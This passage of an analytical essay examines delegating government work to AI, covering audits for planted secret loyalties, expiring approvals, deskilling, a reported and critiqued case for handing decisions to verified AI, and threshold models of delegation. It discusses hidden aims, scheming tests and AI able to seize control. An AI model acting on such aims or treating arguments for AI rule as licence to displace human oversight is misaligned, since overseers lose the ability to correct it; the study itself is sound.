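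The finance ministry could draw up a list of sixty names, including the minister, the leaders of each party, the supplier's executives and the country's largest taxpayers. It would match each with a similar person who had no opportunity to influence the model. If the probe responds three times as strongly to the supplier's chief executive as to the heads of comparable companies, the ministry should investigate. The difference alone wouldn't prove loyalty, because the model may have learned more about that executive, and the agenda warns that ordinary knowledge of a person may be hard to distinguish from loyalty. A narrow loyalty that only a particular signal activates may also leave less trace in the model's internals than a general one.

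Someone who plants a loyalty in a model can study the auditors' methods and keep revising the model until it passes, whereas nobody is working to hide an accident of training. But an executive who could go to prison for it may decide not to try, even if the audit would miss half of all planted loyalties. The executive would also have to worry that the AI wasn't really loyal to anyone. Detection can therefore deter some attempts even if it is much less reliable than the finding the ministry received.

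*AI-enabled coups* notes that many measures that would help stop a small group from seizing power with AI would also help stop AI from seizing it, and gives audits for secret loyalty as an example. A government could therefore order one audit and learn something about both dangers. Whether it could act on the result depends on who receives it. If an audit found that a model was secretly loyal to the supplier's chief executive, for example, the chief executive would be unlikely to publish that finding. The agenda therefore advises governments to obtain their evaluation tools independently of the systems being tested, and companies to restrict even their executives' access to the training process.

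None of this would have helped the claimants who had to renew their benefits every month, because the minister behind that rule did not need a system with a secret loyalty. Inspection can expose a faction that has secretly taken control of a system, but only courts, elections and a free press can restrain the people the system is supposed to obey.

### Approvals that expire and measures that show a loss

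For assurance to protect control over many years, people must be able to change their minds. The researchers examined one version of one model for one job, so parliament could limit its approval to that version, that job and a fixed term, such as selecting audits for two years. The approval would lapse if the supplier retrained the model. Renewal would need another inspection and another vote, and without them the work would return to officials. This puts the burden on those who want the AI to continue. Under a permanent approval, anyone who wanted the decisions back would first have to overcome opposition from the ministry and its supplier.

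At each renewal, members of parliament would need to know how much influence people had lost since the last one. Ordinary economic statistics could mislead them, since Kulveit and colleagues expect output to grow strongly during relative disempowerment. They offer two rough baselines from the United States, where pay for human labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70%. A long fall in both would mean people had a smaller part in producing things and in deciding what gets produced. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, AI's share of the economy as distinct from labour's and capital's, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow it.

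National figures like these would change slowly, so the ministry would need measures of its own. It could count how often officials overrule the AI. A drop from 8% of cases to 0.1% might mean that the AI had improved or that the officials had stopped checking. To tell which, the ministry could add a hundred deliberately wrong decisions to their work each month and count how many they catch. It could also give them the prediction test from agentic interpretability. If inspectors once predicted nine in ten of the system's choices correctly and now predict only five in ten, they are approving decisions they no longer understand.

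### Taking decisions back

An approval's expiry date has no force if nobody can do the work once the approval expires. Handback is the return of delegated decisions from AI systems to people. The forum post on civilisational handoff that adopted Kokotajlo's terms suggests that AI systems might themselves hand decisions back, and that this is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

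A commenter replied that keeping the institutions won't be enough, because they can formally survive while the people in them forget how to do the job. After the handoff the post describes, people mostly answer questions and review proposals. This exercises their judgment of somebody else's solution but gives them no practice in working out the options, choosing under pressure and seeing the decision through. The commenter argued that people can judge difficult work because they have done similar work, so their ability to review it will fade too, and others may not notice because the reviews will still sound competent. The loss may be worst when the AI performs well, since no failure reveals it and spare human capacity looks like a waste of money.

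There is some evidence that experienced professionals lose skill in this way. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The study was observational, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. But a fall of six percentage points in a few months is worrying, especially because these doctors were still doing examinations without AI.

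Newcomers may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better than people who just let it write the code, which gives some support to Kim and colleagues' hope that AI can teach people as well as replace them. But the experiment was small and covered a single short task, so it can't show how much skill an office would lose over ten years.

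The ministry could preserve its auditing skills by giving one audit in ten, chosen at random, to officials who do the whole job without AI. If 5,000 officials used to do the audits, about 500 would stay in practice and could train others. If the AI recovers 20% more unpaid tax per audit than they do, this would cost the ministry a little under 2% of what it could recover, plus the officials' wages. Because the audits are assigned at random, parliament would also get a fair comparison of the AI and the officials at every renewal.

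Five hundred officials couldn't take over all the audits at once, so returning the work to people would still take years of hiring and training. A finance minister looking for savings will also notice that these officials cost more and find less than the AI, and they will be harder to defend as the AI improves. Parliament would do better to set their share of the audits by law at the start, while the other 4,500 officials are still there to insist on it.

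## The case that handing decisions to verified AI is a gain

Keeping 500 officials practised at the work would cost the ministry their wages and a little under 2% of the tax it could recover. The expense is worthwhile only if people may one day have good reason to want the decisions back, and some writers doubt they will. If a system is honest and does the work better than people do, they see each further handover as an improvement and would welcome assurance that lets it happen sooner.

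Davidson thinks withholding control from aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and he objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to treat any transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent and that aligned AI could be much better in every respect, so a transfer might even increase people's effective control of events. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He uses "aligned" to mean more than not trying to kill everyone. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, not by who makes them.

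The fullest statement of this view is the June 2026 essay that Matthew Adelstein wrote under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog while a visiting scholar at Forethought.

### Virtue, competence and speed

In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog mainly argues that AI could decide better than people because it could be more virtuous, more competent and faster. He sees less of a limit on how good an AI could become, because developers can deliberately train it to be compassionate and scrupulous, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to morality. He already finds AI models friendlier and more reflective than people, and suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. Superintelligent AI could also handle problems that people may be unable to solve, such as stopping small groups from threatening whole civilisations. Some threats may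 also develop faster than any human can respond.

The finance ministry could gain in all of these ways. An honest audit system takes no bribes, can compare a million tax returns, and can freeze a fraudulent refund scheme in seconds rather than waiting for officials to meet the following week. Competence and speed are fairly easy to test in such work, but virtue is much harder to test, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an AI's friendliness might be a facade.

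His larger worry is moral error. Almost every past society oppressed some of its members or fought unnecessary wars, and he thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first not to go badly wrong. His main example is the suffering of wild animals, which he says most people have never thought about. He therefore wants AI systems to revise their values through careful reflection rather than preserve the values of the 21st century.

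He also guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world. A world that nobody steers towards any particular values, which he expects if people keep control, would have less than a tenth of that. If the best world scores 100, human control therefore scores below 1. The argument depends heavily on this pessimistic guess. If a handoff led either to the best world or to one worth 0, it would need more than a 1% chance of success to beat human control with a score of 1, but more than a 50% chance if human control scored 50.

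### Conditions for a handoff

These arguments don't support giving power to today's systems. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to AI that met all six of his conditions, including evidence against scheming and a good record on less important work. He names interpretability as one way to get evidence against scheming, and would also accept consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where the AI could have misbehaved. Such behaviour is weaker evidence if the AI can tell when people are testing it. Another condition is skill at philosophy, which he suggests checking by asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better than the best humans. He also wants a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI before they hand over all of them.

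Delegation can expand as assurance improves. The ministry might let the AI propose audits once researchers are 95% confident that it has no hidden aims, let it order them without review at 99%, and put it in charge of benefit payments at 99.9%. Better interpretability would then speed up delegation, as it should on this view.

But the essay is much more about whether to hand over decisions than when. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. Someone could accept his whole argument and still want the ministry to wait twenty years. He does distrust action now that makes a later handoff less likely. He says his argument counts against making it harder for AI to take governmental decisions, though not against limiting profit-maximising AIs that run private firms. A law reserving a tenth of audits for officials might therefore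 trouble him. Yet he also wants any early handoff to be reversible, which requires people who can still do the work.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect most of the powerful people in charge of AI programmes to hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and decisions too late, keeping humans in the loop long after they mostly get in the way. For a time, AI systems could control their own data centres and be able to take over the world if they tried, while humans still handled problems the AIs could solve faster and better. The group isn't confident of this, partly because leaders may have good reasons to keep decisions from an honest AI whose goals differ from theirs.

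If the forecast is right, accurate assurance helps in two ways. Suppose a hundred ministries each give an AI enough access to wreck their tax records in the first year, but don't let it choose audits until the sixth. Five of the systems have hidden aims. Inspections at the start catch four of these and clear the other 96 systems, so about 99% of the clearances are right. Four ministries avoid a danger they would otherwise have accepted. If the other ministries also hand over audits in the second year because of the clearances, the 95 sound systems each do four more years of audits, or 380 years in total. The bad system that was cleared also gets to choose audits sooner, but it could already have wrecked the records.

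Neither benefit is guaranteed. A company racing its rivals may ignore a bad verdict, and a good verdict won't lead to AI taking over decisions that people kept because of the law or professional pride. The forecast is about the leaders of AI programmes, and a finance ministry may behave quite differently.

Kokotajlo also argues for handing trust to AI because people often can't trust each other. The United States and China, for example, might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty permanently. Neither could rely on the other's future leaders to keep the promise, but both might rely on AI systems trained to enforce it. Both governments would have to inspect the systems and believe what they found. Accurate inspections could therefore allow an agreement that honest advice to either government couldn't.

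### Who would lose their say

Bentham's Bulldog argues that human control could exclude far more beings from important decisions than a handoff to AI would. This is his reply to the objection that a handoff would leave most people without a say. He expects almost all future conscious beings to be digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences of their own. Philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates in *Superintelligence* that there could be a quadrillion times as many of them as humans, though Bentham's Bulldog advises against taking that figure too literally. If digital minds deserve political rights, withholding those rights would disenfranchise nearly everyone. Granting them would follow liberal principles, and it would also amount to a handoff because digital minds would far outnumber humans.

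The essay doesn't seem to have drawn a full-length reply, but readers of Forethought's newsletter challenged it in the comments. One doubted its numbers because developers might prefer a few enormous minds to many small ones. Bentham's Bulldog answered that nearly all minds would still be digital if even a few people chose to make many.

Whatever the numbers, this reply supports a different kind of handoff from the ministry's. The ministry lets its AI do audits because the AI is good at them, not because it deserves a vote. Finding that the AI has no hidden aims doesn't show whether it is conscious. So even someone certain that digital minds will deserve rights has no reason to hand over the audits sooner.

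Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which people keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. He thinks people would lose little they value, since few of them care much about distant galaxies. But tax and benefits directly affect people's lives on Earth, so the compromise could leave the whole ministry under human control. It would also depend on the AI systems honoring it for millions of years, long after people had lost any power to enforce it.

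Finally, he replies that democratic participation may matter only for its results. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop, and most voters know little about what they vote on. This won't persuade anyone who values self-government for its own sake, though he adds that the benefits of a handoff could outweigh that loss too.

One reader distinguished control over society's biggest questions from control over one's own life. The reader argued that most people already have almost no political power and might live more freely under a benevolent AI. That is possible, but the two kinds of control are hard to separate. The disabled claimants who had to renew their benefits every month lost some control over their own lives because of a high-level decision.

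### AI rule or AI advice

The fair comparison for handing decisions to an AI is with human officials who have that AI as an adviser. An AI good enough to govern would also be good enough to advise, and officials who could question it might govern much better than they do today. A handoff looks less attractive compared with them than with human government as it is now.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI would still do better alone. He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a complete amateur veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which wouldn't improve Carlsen's play. The comparison works for chess because the amateur and Carlsen agree on what counts as winning. Suppose the ministry's AI wants to audit more restaurants and fewer landlords, and the minister refuses. They may agree about how much tax each group is hiding but disagree about who should bear the burden of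 an audit, and the AI's greater skill at finding unpaid tax doesn't settle that disagreement.

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, a veto can be worth having if the AI's rare mistakes are very costly. Suppose officials veto a hundred decisions, ninety of them wrongly. If each wrong veto costs £1 million and each right one prevents a loss of £20 million, the vetoes cost £90 million and save £200 million. Bentham's Bulldog is right that a veto becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. If only two of the hundred vetoes were right, they would cost £98 million and save £40 million.

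He also expects people to ignore the advice that matters most. Many people who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and a government would probably refuse if its AI advised it to spend heavily on wild animals. The errors left after people consulted an AI would be the ones they least wanted to correct. This is plausible, but it means AI rule would differ most from rule by humans with AI advice where the public objected most strongly. People would need very good evidence of the AI's wisdom before accepting that.

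The need for speed is a better argument against limiting AI to advice, but it applies to only some decisions. An attack on the tax records might need a response within seconds, while a new benefit rule can wait for a month of debate.

However, a system in which humans decide and AI advises may not last. An adviser that wins every argument will end up making the decisions, as in the *AI 2027* story, where the oversight committee stopped objecting. Very persuasive AI could also displace the arguments between people that have helped societies notice their moral mistakes. To keep a real veto, officials need some way to form their own opinions before they hear the AI's.

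### Checking for wisdom

Researchers can test their methods by planting a hidden aim in a model, because they then know what the methods should find. Nobody has known answers like this for moral questions, so it is much harder to get evidence that an AI is wise than evidence that it isn't scheming.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that philosophical answers generally can't be verified, but he puts the odds at perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He is optimistic partly because people know some things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical knowledge, yet they acquired some, so he thinks AI could too.

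In one of his proposals, human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to produce systems slightly better than most human philosophers. Those systems grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if judges can recognise philosophy better than their own, as many people can recognise a great philosopher without being able to match him. Small failures could also add up. If each generation has a 95% chance of choosing sound successors, and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance that the tenth is sound is only about 60%.

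Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder may not lead to the truth. The best Kantian, who grounds morality in duty, might reason as well as the best utilitarian, who judges acts by the welfare they produce, and the two would still disagree. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him on a Forethought podcast, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. They also discussed the risk that people would reject moral conclusions that seemed weird, and so lock in something mediocre.

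In the other main proposal, from Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then trust the best performer's answers on ethics. This has the advantage of producing a real score. But the habits that help with forecasting may not help with moral philosophy, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

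He suggests combining such methods and trusting the conclusions on which they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the systems learned from similar data, because they may share blind spots. Interpretability could help a little by exposing an AI that merely tells its examiners what they want to hear. It could show whether the reasons an AI gives actually produce its answers, but not whether those reasons are good.

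Even if AI never solves ethics, Bentham's Bulldog expects future models to make more sensible decisions than people. He ranks current models above most philosophy undergraduates but below doctoral students, and expects later ones to surpass the best human philosophers at least somewhat. They would still probably miss most of the value he thinks is possible. A ministry could test whether AI decides more sensibly by comparing its decisions in hard benefit cases with those of experienced officials. The test would need judges, who might disagree about which decisions were better.

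The six conditions also conflict with each other. One of Forethought's readers asked why an AI aligned with human values would adopt a different morality if it concluded that human values were wrong. The conditions require the system to be willing to revise its values, but the ministry's researchers cleared only the aims it had when they examined it. If it revises its values, it may end up with aims nobody has inspected. The ministry could inspect it again after every major change, but then delegation could proceed only as fast as the inspections.

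*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans aren't safe, and so can't safely build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. It also expresses doubt that aligned AI would fix this by helping people think or by thinking for them. Bentham's Bulldog has a similarly low opinion of human judgment but draws almost the opposite conclusion. However, his plan still needs flawed humans to write the first tests of wisdom and decide which systems have passed.

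### Delegates nobody can vote out

Bentham's Bulldog compares a handoff to representative democracy, in which people already let others decide for them. But voters can remove their representatives, who also have to live under the laws they pass. The Forethought podcast considered elected AI representatives, including a "President Claude". Elections would preserve the power of removal if only people voted. If digital minds voted too, a country of 50 million people might have 5 billion digital voters. Its human citizens would then have about 1% of the vote, too little to remove a representative on their own.

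His other comparison is with future generations, who eventually take over every society without anyone deciding to give them power. Older people often dislike the values of the young, but few would stop them from ever taking charge. That transfer takes decades, though, and for most of that time old and young vote and hold office together. Every generation also gets a turn. Bentham's Bulldog points out that few people object to denying children the vote, but children get it when they grow up, while people who had handed their decisions to AI might never get them back.

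He proposes that people could reverse early handoffs through a legal process like a constitutional convention. He answers the objection that handing over power is irreversible by arguing that keeping it can be too, since humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. The risks still aren't equal. A parliament that keeps its powers this year can hand them over next year if the evidence improves. Once far more capable systems run the courts and the army, parliament can take its powers back only if those systems cooperate. Accurate assurance that they would obey a lawful recall would therefore be extremely valuable, provided it stayed true as their values changed.

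The most worrying objection from Forethought's readers concerns the people who control the AI. States and companies can rewrite an AI's mind in a way they can't rewrite a human's. One reader feared they would create huge numbers of digital voters to vote in their interests. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AI controlled by such groups presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that he supports handing decisions only to AI that is. The reader answered that a company could make its systems virtuous to win people's trust, wait until the systems had power, and then take control of them.

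That answer is strong, because even a correct assessment of an AI can't rule out later tampering. The ministry's supplier could deliver an honest AI, wait ten years until 37,000 officials had gone, and then alter it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require leading models from rival developers to agree on a plan before handing over power, with outside investigators checking for collusion. The reader thought a small conspiracy could manipulate them all. Even if the models agreed at the start, that wouldn't protect the ministry from a later change. To protect itself, the ministry would need to inspect every update and make sure the supplier couldn't install one without its consent.

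## When assurance changes what is delegated, and when competition decides

If the ministry inspected every update, it could keep relying on its AI for the work it had already handed over. Whether it would hand over more depends on how dangerous officials think each further step is and what they would lose by holding back. A simple model can separate these two influences.

### A threshold for each function

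Let *b* be the benefit of handing a function to an AI system, *L* the loss if the system is misaligned, and *p* the probability that it is. The handover is worthwhile when the expected loss, *pL*, is less than *b*. This means *p* must be below *b/L*, which is the function's delegation threshold.

Researchers then inspect the system's internals. Their test catches a misaligned system with probability *s* (the detection rate) and wrongly fails a sound one with probability *f* (the false-alarm rate). If the system passes, the probability that it is misaligned becomes:

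*p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]*

The numerator is the probability that a system is misaligned and passes, and the denominator is the probability that a system passes. An official who relies on *p′* has accurate assurance.

Suppose the ministry is considering delegating three functions: answering taxpayers' letters, choosing audits and paying benefits. In this invented example, delegating each function brings a benefit of 1, but a misaligned system would do damage of 10 if it answered the letters, 100 if it chose the audits and 1,000 if it made the payments. The thresholds for the probability of misalignment are therefore 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Before any test, officials put that probability at 5%, so they delegate only the letters, at an expected loss of 0.5.

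A test with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% lowers the probability that a passing system is misaligned to about 0.55%. The ministry now delegates the audits too. If it doesn't use systems that fail, the chance that a misaligned one enters service is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and the expected loss is 0.5% of 110, or 0.55. If the test instead detects 99% of misaligned systems, the probability for a passing system falls to about 0.055%, the ministry delegates all three functions, and the expected loss is 0.555.

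| Test | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Functions handed over | Expected loss | Loss if only the letters went to AI | Loss if all three went to AI regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% (no test) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55.5 |
| Catches 90% | 0.55% | 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5.55 |
| Catches 99% | 0.055% | 3 | 0.555 | 0.005 | 0.555 |

If the ministry had still delegated only the letters, the better test would have cut its expected loss a hundredfold, to 0.005. Instead the expected loss rose slightly, because the ministry used the whole improvement to delegate more. It had good reason to, since its expected benefit minus its expected loss rose from 0.5 to about 2.15, even allowing for the sound systems that the test wrongly rejected. But that calculation doesn't account for officials and citizens having less to decide.

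If one system does all three jobs, the ministry's risk also changes from a 5% chance of losing 10 to a 0.05% chance of losing 1,110. The expected losses are nearly the same, but a country that could recover from the smaller loss might not recover from the larger one.

The loss stays so steady only because each function is ten times as dangerous as the one before. If the three losses were 10, 25 and 40, the ministry would still start with the letters alone and hand over everything after the better test, but its expected loss would fall from 0.5 to below 0.04. In the original example, a small improvement in the test can increase the expected loss. Raising the detection rate from 98% to 98.5% brings the benefit payments under their threshold, so the ministry hands them over too, and the expected loss jumps from 0.11 to 0.83. After that, the ministry has nothing left to hand over, so better tests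 can only reduce the loss, which is below 0.06 at a detection rate of 99.9%.

So the model doesn't support a general claim that better assurance leaves people no safer. But it gives a reason to ask, before each improvement in interpretability, which functions people are withholding from AI and how much worse a failure in those functions would be.

### When rivals set the pace

The ministry could wait for the test because nobody else was competing to pay its benefits. Many firms and some parts of government do face competition, and on one view this will make them delegate to AI regardless of what researchers find.

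Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. Besides the penalty for strict oversight, they point out that a firm needs years to train an expert but can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, so investors will prefer firms that rely on AI. Employers also owe their workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but face few equivalent costs for AI. And once people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, so the human alternative gets worse even before AI can replace it.

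Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face similar incentives. A country that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't, and the advantage of moving first may be especially large in military uses. AI can also apply new regulations almost at once and may cost less than officials in the long run. It could give governments more control too, because an AI system doesn't take bribes or build up a following of its own, but they say this holds only if the government really does control the system. A ruler who distrusts his AI gets no such benefit, so in this case assurance would strengthen one of the incentives that are supposed to drive delegation with or without it.

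These arguments about incentives don't establish how strong the pressure is in any particular office, but the model can indicate how strong it would have to be to change a decision. If an organisation loses *r* in business or influence by holding back, its threshold rises from *b/L* to *(b + r)/L*. For example, an insurer's equivalents of the ministry's three functions might be answering letters, choosing which claims to investigate and paying claims. With the same benefits and losses as before, and the same 5% probability of misalignment, the insurer hands over investigations without any test if it would lose more than 4 by holding back. For payments, it would have to lose more than 49, or about fifty times the benefit of the handover itself.

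A firm facing bankruptcy might be under that much pressure. Suppose the cost of holding back each function is 60. The insurer then delegates all three untested, at an expected loss of 55.5. A test that catches 99% of misaligned systems cuts this loss a hundredfold, to 0.555, and doesn't increase delegation, because the insurer was already delegating all three functions. Anyone who thinks competition has already decided how much firms will delegate should therefore welcome accurate assurance, since it makes delegation that is coming anyway less dangerous.

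However, the figure of 0.555 assumes that the insurer leaves failed systems unused, and the same pressure makes that doubtful. With these error rates, a system that fails has about a 51% chance of being misaligned. An insurer that would lose 60 by holding back would still use it for letters and investigations, because 51% is below its thresholds for those tasks, which are now 610% and 61%. This adds more than 5 to the expected loss, bringing the total to about 6. The test still helps a great deal, but the expected loss is roughly ten times the original figure. The insurer would do better if it could quickly get another system that passed, or if the law made approval a condition of use for it and its rivals.

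Through competition, a test can also affect firms that don't use it. For example, two insurers under little pressure might each have delegated only their letters. Then a system passes inspection at one of them, which correctly delegates investigations to it as well. That insurer's prices fall, and the other, which has no access to the test, now loses 5 by holding back. This raises the second insurer's threshold for investigations from 1% to 6%, so it delegates them to an uninspected system with a 5% chance of being misaligned. The first insurer's decision adds 0.05 to its own expected loss, while the second's adds 5. Most of the added risk therefore comes from the uninspected system, even though the inspection of the other was correct. Giving every competitor access to the same test would remove most of that risk.

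### Where caution still binds

When a system passes its test, assurance changes the decision only if the function's threshold lies between *p′* and *p*. If the threshold is above *p*, the organisation has handed over the function without waiting for the test. If it is below *p′*, even a system that passes looks too dangerous. The worry that accurate assurance will speed the loss of human influence is therefore strongest where people could hand over a function and would gain by it, but are holding back because they distrust the AI.

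In much ordinary business, that suspicion probably isn't what holds people back. A retailer's stock orders do limited damage when they go wrong, and its rivals are automating theirs. Suspicion is more likely to hold back the automation of a whole country's pension payments, because the possible damage is enormous, no competitor is trying to win the pensioners, and a finance minister can be careful for years. Weapons are harder to classify, because generals may fear a rival's army as much as their own machines. A correct clearance could lead them to delegate a great deal at once if they fear their own machines more, but it would only make their choice safer if they fear the enemy more.

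The model leaves out obstacles to delegation other than suspicion, such as the law and professional pride. If a minister values deciding audits herself at 1.2 and the AI would bring a benefit of 1, no evidence about the AI's aims will persuade her to delegate them.

### Trust in subordinates

Economists and political scientists studied when bosses delegate long before anyone could delegate to AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent choose among projects whose merits neither knows at first. The agent has probability *e* of learning which project he prefers, and the principal has probability *E* of learning which she prefers. Her preferred project would bring her *B*, while his would bring her *αB* on average. *α* measures how far their interests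 agree, and it equals 1 when his preferred project is always as good for her as her own.

A principal with the formal right to decide overrules the agent if she knows what she wants. If she doesn't know, she approves whatever he proposes, because she might pick something worse. The agent then has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even though he has no formal right to decide.

One of their results closely matches the threshold model. Other things being equal, a principal is more likely to delegate decisions that matter little to her or on which she can trust the agent. A low *B* corresponds to a small *L*, and a high *α* to a small *p*. The prediction that assurance leads to delegation was therefore already standard for human subordinates.

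The theory also predicts, as the threshold model does not, that trust makes a principal less willing to find things out for herself. Knowing her own favourite is worth *B* to her, and relying on the agent is worth *eαB*, so she gains *(1 − eα)B* by being informed. Suppose the minister's *B* is 100 and the AI has a proposal ready 90% of the time. If its proposals serve her half as well as her own choice would, being informed is worth 55 to her. If assurance means they serve her 99% as well, being informed is worth about 11. She will sensibly spend less time on the files and approve more of what the AI suggests, so the AI's real authority will grow without any decision to delegate.

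Ministers will probably keep the formal right to decide but rarely use it. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving up that right is to encourage initiative. An employee whose boss keeps overruling him stops looking for good ideas, and a right that she can't take back encourages him to start again. An AI system may not need such encouragement. If it would look just as hard either way, the formula for the principal's payoff implies that giving up her veto brings the minister no benefit and lowers her payoff by *eE(1 − α)B*, which is what she loses in the cases where both know what they want and they disagree. If she would be informed half the time, that loss is 22.5 when *α* is 50%, and 0.45 when it is 99%. On this reasoning she should keep the veto, though after accurate assurance it is worth so little that a modest saving in salaries could persuade her to drop it.

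Several conditions that Aghion and Tirole associate with real authority are common in government offices, including urgent decisions and superiors who have too much to supervise. Their list also includes better measurement of performance, though one might expect a boss who can measure results to keep tighter control.

Whether knowledge leads to delegation depends on what the knowledge is about. Evidence that the AI is honest improves the minister's knowledge of her agent and raises *α*. An explanation of why restaurants that buy their food for cash escape audit improves her knowledge of the decision itself and raises *E*. Aghion and Tirole find that a very well-informed principal should keep control, and in their model she gains nothing by giving up a decision once *E* is at least as high as *α*. So an inspection report on a system could make the minister more willing to delegate, while a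 good conversation with the same system could make her less willing. Interpretability research that only certifies models will tend to increase delegation more than research that also teaches people what the models know.

Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as cheating on taxes, and closer checking reliably improves behaviour. Planting a security hole is misconduct of this kind. A preference for auditing restaurants rather than landlords is closer to the disagreements in Aghion and Tirole's model, and no finding about hidden aims would remove that disagreement. Interpretability assurance therefore raises *α* only to the extent that suspicion of the AI's motives was keeping it low.

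Aghion and Tirole also consider arrangements in which the principal can take a decision back, but only at a cost, as when a legislature impeaches a president. She steps in only if the loss from leaving the agent alone exceeds that cost. Suppose that stopping the audit system and returning the work to officials costs the ministry 20 in the first year, when it still has a full staff, and 200 ten years later, when most of the staff have left. The ministry would take that step over an error that costs 100 in the first year, but would tolerate the same error ten years later, although its legal powers hadn't changed.

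In political science, the principal is usually a legislature and the agent is an agency that knows more than the legislators do. *Delegation* (2013), a textbook chapter, says the principal gains expertise but loses some control over policy. The field usually starts from the "ally principle", that principals give more authority to agents who share their preferences. If it holds, a finding that an AI has no hidden aims should win it more authority. But Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, point to many cases in history and institutional practice where the principle fails. For instance, a parliament might put a critic of the government in charge of auditing it, and accurate assurance about the candidates' aims wouldn't settle who gets that job.

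*Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) tested how far the field's conclusions depend on its usual assumptions. Surprisingly few required the principal to be risk-averse, but surprisingly many required uncertainty to be the same whichever policy the agent chose. The threshold model produces delegation without risk aversion, but it does assume that the AI is equally likely to be misaligned in every job. That assumption could fail, because paying benefits could give a system opportunities that answering letters did not. If the true probability of misalignment after the better test were 0.2% for payments, officials who understood this would keep making payments themselves, while officials who didn't would delegate them at twice the risk they meant to accept.

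### Seat belts and faster driving

The ministry that turned all its extra safety into extra delegation behaved like a driver who drives faster after putting on a seat belt. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of the first American car-safety rules. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

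The rules, which date from 1966, required seat belts and other safety equipment in every new car. Peltzman and his assistant estimated how many people would have died without the rules and found no benefit. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that there were more accidents, each tended to do less harm, and the number of drivers killed stayed the same. The economist David Henderson instead says in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* that the study found fewer deaths inside cars but more among pedestrians and motorcyclists.

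Critics soon questioned the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the equipment's direct protection seemed to far outweigh it. Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still thinks that any regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and says his critics accept this and disagree only about how much.

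Cohen and Einav ran a better test in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They followed seat-belt use and road deaths in all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, while nearly every state introduced a law requiring belts. People are more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, which can make belts look as if they cause deaths, so the study used the changes in belt use that the laws produced. It also counted deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately. Belts can't protect these people, so more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should have died if belted drivers had become careless.

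Cohen and Einav found that each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, with no significant effect on people outside cars. Raising use from 68% to 90% would have saved between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year. The federal government had estimated 5,536, so belts did less good than officials claimed, but careless driving doesn't seem to be the reason. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5–9%. Most of the paper's estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars, but a few showed a rise, so some drivers may still drive less carefully when belted.

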